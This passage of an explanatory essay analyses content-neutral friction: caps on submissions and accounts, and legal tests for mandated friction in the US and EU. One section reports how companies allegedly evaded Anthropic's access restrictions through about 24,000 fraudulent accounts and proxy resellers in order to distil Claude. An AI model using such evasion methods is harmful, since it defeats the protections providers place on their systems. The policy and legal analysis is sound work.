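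Under the same notice, NIH will not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be original. To enforce that rule, NIH has to detect AI-written text, and it can miss some of that text or flag work that a person wrote. NIH can enforce the cap just by counting each investigator's applications. If an investigator submitted 40, NIH would turn away 34 of them, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

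Amazon set a much looser cap in September 2023, limiting authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. It described the cap as a protection against abuse and said it had not seen a spike in new titles. An author can still publish 1,095 books a year, so the cap can only stop publishing on an industrial scale.

Academic conferences and journals followed in 2026. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a flood of papers would make meaningful discussion impossible. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, limited each author to 20 submissions.

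Neither cap prevented rapid growth in submissions. STOC's public list for its 2027 meeting had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two meetings. The organisers had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely. Submissions to ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

The arithmetic explains how this can happen. If *A* people submit papers, each on at most *c* of them, and the average paper has *k* authors, the maximum number of papers is:

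*A* × *c* / *k*

With three authors per paper, 3,000 people could submit 5,000 papers to STOC without anyone exceeding the limit of five. The cap restricts the number of papers per author (*c*), but AI can also increase the number of authors (*A*) by enabling more people to write a paper.

STOC might have received even more papers without the cap. Its list gives the authors' names, so anyone can count how many people reached five. If very few did, the cap can't have reduced the total by much. ICLR reported that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded 20 submissions the year before, so its limit of 20 could hardly have affected the total.

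ICLR added a tighter rule for newcomers. An author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the previous year's papers had no qualified author, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted several. The rule would therefore have affected at most 8 percent of all submissions, and each of those authors could still have submitted one.

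STOC has another requirement that may limit the total more effectively than the cap. For each paper, an author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* prohibit AI-generated presentations. The cap doesn't affect authors until their sixth paper, but the video takes time for every paper. For 1,665 papers, authors would have to record at least 555 hours of video. STOC treats any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn, so fewer than 1,665 may still be under review.

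The video is only partly content-neutral. It takes the same time for every paper of a given length, but reviewers may reject a paper solely for a poor talk, and that judgment depends on the talk's content.

### Whom the caps hurt

The *American Journal of Political Science* has one of the strictest caps. Since November 4, 2026, it has allowed each person no more than three submissions in any 12 months. Its submissions had risen by 19 percent in a year, and one scholar had sent in six manuscripts within four months, according to the journal's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026).

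The editors argue that the cap is very unlikely to exclude good work, because they know of nobody who has published more than three articles in the journal in a year. ICLR makes a similar argument, noting that no author had more than 20 papers accepted. But this reasoning works only if authors can tell which of their papers the reviewers will like. Suppose one paper in ten is good enough and an author can't tell which. Submitting six papers would yield 0.6 acceptances on average and submitting three would yield 0.3, so the cap would halve this author's expected publications even if nobody had ever published more than three.

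Authors can probably tell to some extent which of their papers are best, and the editors hope the cap will encourage them to send only those. Many ICLR authors who submitted more than 20 papers had acceptance rates well below average. They may have submitted papers they knew to be weak, but their low acceptance rates don't show that a cap would have led them to choose their best papers.

Caps also affect people who have not reached them. At the political science journal, a paper is ineligible if any of its authors has reached the limit, so a student whose supervisor has already submitted three papers with other people may have to wait months or go to another journal. The editors allow each person to request one extra submission a year, partly because of concern about large research groups. ICLR set its limit as high as 20 because junior researchers can't always control which papers their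 supervisors expect to co-author.

ICLR says its cap may also hurt experienced researchers from other fields, who count as newcomers if they have published only outside the conferences on its list, and junior researchers with several good papers left over from earlier rounds because of poor reviews. NIH's cap similarly hurts unlucky applicants because it counts resubmissions. An investigator who has to submit every proposal twice can pursue only three ideas a year.

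The period also matters, because an author limited to three papers per calendar year could submit three in December and three more in January. The journal prevents this with a rolling limit, which counts the 12 months before each submission. NIH uses calendar years and assigns each application to the year in which its advisers will meet to consider it, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*.

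None of these institutions has measured how much good work its cap keeps out. The nearest evidence is about a milder kind of friction, requiring people to log in. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis (websites that visitors write and edit together) that suddenly began requiring an account to edit. The requirement slightly increased the number of new accounts but reduced contributions, including those from people who already had an account. It deterred a large portion of low-quality contributions, but the vast majority of those it deterred were of higher quality.

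Those two findings are compatible because most contributions were good to begin with. Suppose a wiki receives 90 good edits and 10 bad ones a day, and a login requirement stops 60 percent of the bad edits and 20 percent of the good ones. The wiki then loses 6 bad edits and 18 good ones a day. If it measured only vandalism, it would consider the requirement a success because it wouldn't count the lost good edits.

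The same calculation could favour a cap on submissions if most of the papers it stops are poor. The balance could also differ from that on a wiki, because an editor who finds a bad edit can undo it in seconds, while a reviewer may need days to find the error in a bad proof. Hill and Shaw's result is therefore a reason to measure how many good submissions a cap stops, but it can't be used to predict that number.

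### When accounts are cheap

How much a cap per account achieves depends on the price of an extra account. Someone who wants to take *V* actions a day under a cap of *c* needs *V*/*c* accounts, and if each costs *k*, the total cost is:

*k* × *V* / *c*

Someone who wants to take 500 actions a day under a cap of 20 per account needs 25 accounts. These cost $2.50 in total at ten cents each, or $250 at $10 each. Halving the cap doubles the cost of evasion, but it also halves the allowance of honest heavy users. Doubling the price of an account also doubles the cost of evasion, without lowering the cap.

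In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models for distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic, they evaded its restrictions with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, through which they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they got some of this access through proxy services that resell the use of Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

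Each account made about 670 exchanges on average, or 22 a day if spread evenly over a month, which is no more than many programmers need. A cap strict enough to stop the copying would therefore have cut off ordinary customers, and the companies could have responded by opening more accounts. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar requests and shared payment methods, which requires judging who is behind the accounts.

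Academic caps are harder to evade with invented identities because a paper under a false name does little for its author's career. The political science journal nevertheless forbids people to create several profiles. ICLR is more concerned about "gift authorships", in which a qualified reviewer agrees to be listed as an author of a newcomer's paper without having worked on it, so that the paper escapes the limit of one.

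### Fees, identity checks and proof of personhood

A fee is simple to collect and makes extra accounts expensive, but it works best against people who gain little from each account. At $10 a month, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000 a month. That would be too much for most spammers but might be worth it to a company that wants to copy a leading model. Criminals can also pay with stolen cards, while honest users who can't afford the fee lose access. A fee can also fail to stop misuse by paying customers. Grok's paywall left them free to do what had caused the outcry.

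Identity checks are harder to get past with money alone. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before their programs can use certain models, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The 90-day rule is a rate limit on identities instead of requests. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, three categories that people had often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

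These checks create their own risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, collected partly to settle disputes about age. People without a suitable document can't pass such a check, and some people with good reasons to stay anonymous won't want to take one. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abusive partner or an illness may give up if the company asks for a passport first.

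*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a way to limit accounts without identifying their owners:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential.
2. The person's device stores the credential.
3. When the person opens an account, the device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is.
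4. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site.

The website can then limit each person to one account, and two websites can't compare their codes to track the same person. The system protects privacy much better than submitting a copy of a passport does, but the first step still excludes people who can't meet the issuer's requirements. If several issuers operate independently, one person may also obtain several credentials.

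A credential system can't stop people from renting out their credentials. A proxy service that now creates 20,000 false accounts would need 20,000 willing people, which would be slower and more expensive but still possible. This may be enough protection for a company that only wants to slow down spam.

### Models that people can download

Providers can enforce their limits only when a model runs on their own computers. Once someone downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs the model on their own machine, the provider can no longer count conversations, charge for images or close the account. Only the speed of the hardware and the price of electricity then limit how much the model can produce.

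People could make sexualised images of others before Grok offered this option. Fontana and colleagues cite research by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), who found many downloadable models on the websites Hugging Face and Civitai for making such images of people without their consent. A restriction on Grok therefore can't stop a determined person, but it can restore some of the work of finding a tool, running it and posting the result. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, far below Grok's output in those nine days. Videos take longer to make than images, so friction accounts for only part of that difference.

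Caps set by recipients don't have this weakness. NIH can count an investigator's applications without knowing whether a commercial chatbot or a downloaded model helped write them.

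## What the law allows

WhatsApp can cap forwarding in the United States without raising a constitutional question, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A law requiring such a cap would raise one, and whether it survived would depend largely on whether courts found that it regulated speech because of its content.

A content-based law singles out speech for its topic or message. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, which means the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. Content-neutral laws face the lighter "intermediate scrutiny". Frischmann and Benesch quote the law professor Leslie Kendrick's observation that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny. Recent rulings on social media suggest that laws fail intermediate scrutiny more often than this implies.

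### The lighter test

In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld fines on Jehovah's Witnesses who had marched through Manchester, New Hampshire, without a parade licence. It reasoned that a city may regulate the "time, place, and manner" of a march to keep public order. The modern test for such rules has three parts:

1. The government can justify the rule without referring to what anyone says.
2. The rule serves a significant public interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.
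3. People still have ample other ways to get their message across.

A content-neutral rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive one available. In 1989 the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of public concerts by requiring performers to use the city's own sound system and technician.

The first part became stricter in 2015, in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. An Arizona town had set much tighter limits on signs giving directions to events than on political signs. Officials said they cared about traffic safety and appearances, but the Court held that a good motive doesn't make a law content-neutral if it sorts speech by subject. A law that treats all subjects alike can still count as content-based if lawmakers passed it because they disliked a message.

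Under *Reed*, a law can be struck down because of exceptions meant to make it more lenient. An appeals court reluctantly struck down an Illinois city's restrictions on begging, although it thought the city had drawn distinctions in order to restrict less speech. A forwarding cap that exempted useful messages, such as flood warnings and scholarship notices, could face the same problem, because someone would have to read a message to know whether it was exempt. The Supreme Court relaxed *Reed* slightly in 2022, when it upheld different rules for signs on and off a business's premises, even though an official might have to read a sign to tell which rules applied.

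### Friction as a rule about time, place and manner

Frischmann and Benesch argue that a law requiring friction online can resemble a ban on megaphones in the middle of the night. The government may regulate how, when and where people try to reach others, but not who speaks or what they say. Friction usually makes communication slower or less convenient, not impossible, and people can almost always use another channel.

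They think many measures that companies have already adopted would pass the test if a law required them. They list forwarding limits, screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing as possible subjects for legislation. A law that told companies which posts to remove would not qualify, nor would friction that looked neutral but discriminated in practice. They also discuss delays based on the distance between two people, either geographically or in a social network. They concede that two of their examples would probably fail even the lighter test.

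Frischmann and Benesch are arguing for the law to change direction more than describing it as it stands. They accept that, under prevailing views, courts would apply strict scrutiny to a law requiring friction on forwarding, and would probably strike it down.

The comparison with megaphones also has a weakness. Loud music wakes people whatever the lyrics, but a rumour about kidnappers does harm because of what it says. If a state defended a forwarding cap as a way to reduce false news, it would be justifying a content-neutral rule by referring to content. Frischmann and Benesch suggest preventing violence between groups as a legitimate aim, which sounds more neutral, but a court might still ask why forwarded messages lead to violence. A state could more safely cite harms that come from volume alone, such as floods of unwanted messages.

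The state would also need evidence for the second part of the test. No study has isolated the effect of WhatsApp's caps on violence, and most of the viral messages researchers examined were not misinformation. A judge could reasonably conclude that a compulsory cap burdened a lot of speech for an uncertain benefit.

### The NUDGE Act

In 2022, U.S. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the *Social Media NUDGE Act* to gather evidence before imposing any rules. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would have spent up to a year identifying "content-agnostic interventions", which the bill defined as changes to a platform that don't rely on the substance of users' posts or alter the platform's core functionality. The bill's examples included screen-time alerts, prompts to read something before sharing it, and reasonable limits on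 creating accounts and sharing content.

The Federal Trade Commission would then have decided which measures each group of platforms had to adopt, choosing only from those in the study. The rules would have covered platforms with more than 20 million monthly users in the United States. A platform could have sought an exemption from a measure that was technically infeasible, created a security risk or substantially changed the platform's core functionality. That last ground could have caused disputes, since a messaging company might have argued that easy forwarding is part of its core functionality.

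The bill would also have required each platform to measure the effects of the steps it took and publish the results every year. This could have been the bill's most useful requirement, because WhatsApp and Twitter released only a few figures of their own choosing.

Brookings' *Senator Klobuchar nudges social media companies to improve content moderation* called the NUDGE Act a thoughtful and promising attempt at content-neutral regulation. In *Assessing the NUDGE Act*, the law professor Ellen Goodman liked the idea of slowing viral posts but found the bill's language too loose and its measures vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Techdirt's *Senator Klobuchar's Next Unconstitutional Speech Control Bill* (2022) argued that the bill's neutrality was a pretense, noting that Klobuchar had promoted it as a way to hold platforms accountable for amplifying "harmful content". The bill's findings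 also mention viral harmful content, which would have given challengers some evidence of a content-based purpose.

The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3608*, and lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023, so no court had to rule on it.

### Time limits and design rules in court

States have since passed their own laws, mostly to protect children. Virginia's law comes closest to a rate limit. From January 1, 2026, it required social media platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each service, unless a parent raised or lowered the limit. Platforms had to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users were under 16, and faced penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

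NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the law on February 27 while the case continued. The judge held that the law was content-based, as in *Reed*, because it exempted services that consisted mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping, as well as interactive games. Virginia had argued that the limit was neutral because children could spend their hour on anything they liked.

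The law then failed strict scrutiny, because Virginia could have encouraged parents to use existing controls instead. The judge thought it would probably fail the lighter test too. The law made adults prove their age to use the platforms, and it left out games, which can also be addictive. It also treated similar speech differently. A child could watch a long religious programme on a streaming service but would need a parent's permission to watch a church service of the same length on YouTube.

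Virginia appealed. One appeals judge told the state's lawyer that the law had a "Big Brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. In August a divided appeals court refused to let the state enforce the limit, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reported.

Florida's law is much harsher but has done better in court. It bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. Instead of exempting topics, it identifies platforms by how they work and how much children use them. A platform is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

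- Users can upload content or see what other users post or do.
- At least 10 percent of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day or more on it.
- Its algorithms use data about users to select content for them.
- It has at least one "addictive feature", such as infinite scrolling, autoplay or push notifications.

A trial judge found this law content-neutral but blocked it in June 2025. In November, Judge Branch (2025) agreed in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* that the law was probably neutral, but concluded that it would probably pass the lighter test and let Florida enforce it during the appeal. On October 14, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously overturned the injunction. According to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026), they held that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary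 to protect minors from social media addiction. The case now returns to the trial court.

A ban on accounts has therefore fared better than an hour a day that parents could change. Virginia's exemptions explain part of this, but the courts also disagreed about similar features of the two laws:

| Question | Virginia trial court | Branch's order on Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Is it neutral to regulate users' posts but not a service's own programmes? | No, it reflects a preference about content | Yes, it concerns the form of expression |
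| Can a law leave out other addictive services? | No, this suggests poor tailoring | Yes, a state can tackle part of a problem |

A platform could apply a general forwarding cap without checking anyone's age, so the cap would avoid one of the problems in these cases.

Two other appeals court decisions in 2026 also favoured states. In October the court that had ruled for Florida rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law requiring parental consent for under-16s to have accounts. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that NetChoice had not given enough evidence about the law's full range of uses to have all of it struck down. The court did not hold that every use of the law was constitutional. In June another appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors. In Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, Mike Masnick accused the judges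 of accepting a moral panic about social media and ignoring evidence that its effects on children are more complicated.

### Sharing, hidden aims and platforms' own speech

These rulings partly answer the main objections to compulsory friction. One objection is that limiting sharing also limits speech. Florida claimed that its law only regulated contracts between platforms and children, but Branch rejected this because the law determined who could speak and read on certain platforms. A compulsory forwarding cap would probably face First Amendment review for the same reason. It could survive that review, but being content-neutral wouldn't guarantee it. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts buffer zone around abortion clinics because it burdened more speech than necessary, even though the Court held that it was content-neutral.

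Another objection is that lawmakers could use a neutral rule against speech they dislike. Courts look for evidence of such a purpose, but unequal effects alone don't make a rule content-based. A law requiring Twitter's quote-tweet prompt could therefore count as neutral even though the prompt reduced sharing of left-leaning outlets more than of right-leaning ones. In the Florida case, the judges noted that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). Such scrutiny protects against crude targeting, but a legislature that knew a prompt would slow one side more could choose it for that reason without saying so.

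Platforms also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment can protect a company's choices in compiling and curating other people's speech. The Virginia court relied on this when it let NetChoice sue on its members' behalf. Frischmann and Benesch argue, however, that this protection can't credibly cover every decision a company makes about its software. A rule that changed how Facebook ranks posts would interfere with curation much more directly than a cap on forwarding WhatsApp messages, which the company can't read and doesn't select.

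### AI output

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her decision.

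If chatbot output is protected speech, a law limiting conversations to 20 turns has a much better chance of surviving a court challenge than one banning conversations about a particular subject. If it isn't, states have more freedom to regulate what chatbots write, and lawmakers have less legal reason to prefer a neutral cap. Even then, a cap would limit what users can write and read, so it might still need to pass the lighter test that courts apply to content-neutral laws.

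### Payments and deletions by AI agents

Most limits on an agent's actions probably raise no free-speech issue. Branch's order cites an established rule that general economic regulations can burden speech indirectly without creating a constitutional problem. A limit of ten payments an hour for every agent looks like such a regulation, as do the SEC's limits on trading programs. Deleting a database doesn't normally express anything, so a mandatory waiting period before deletions should be easy to defend.

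However, a law that singles out people engaged in speech, such as a payment limit that applies only to newspapers' agents, would trigger First Amendment review. A cap on political donations made through agents would also trigger review, because the Supreme Court has treated limits on political spending as limits on speech since 1976. A cap on emails or posts would restrict communication directly, and the person who told the agent to send them could challenge the cap even if the agent has no rights.

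The law therefore most readily allows limits on the actions that make agents different from chatbots, such as moving money and changing files. This reasoning extends older cases to a new technology, and courts could reach a different conclusion.

### Design duties in the European Union

The European Union regulates design more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections and public health. The measures it lists include changing a service's design or how it works. A platform could comply by adding content-neutral friction, but it could also improve its moderation instead. EU law also protects freedom of expression. It requires restrictions to be proportionate, but doesn't draw the sharp American distinction between content-based and neutral rules.

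The EU's AI Act goes further and requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that a person can override or stop them. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border control.

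The two-person rule requires a confirmation step no matter whom the system identifies. Like an approval prompt for an AI agent, it helps only if the second person really checks.
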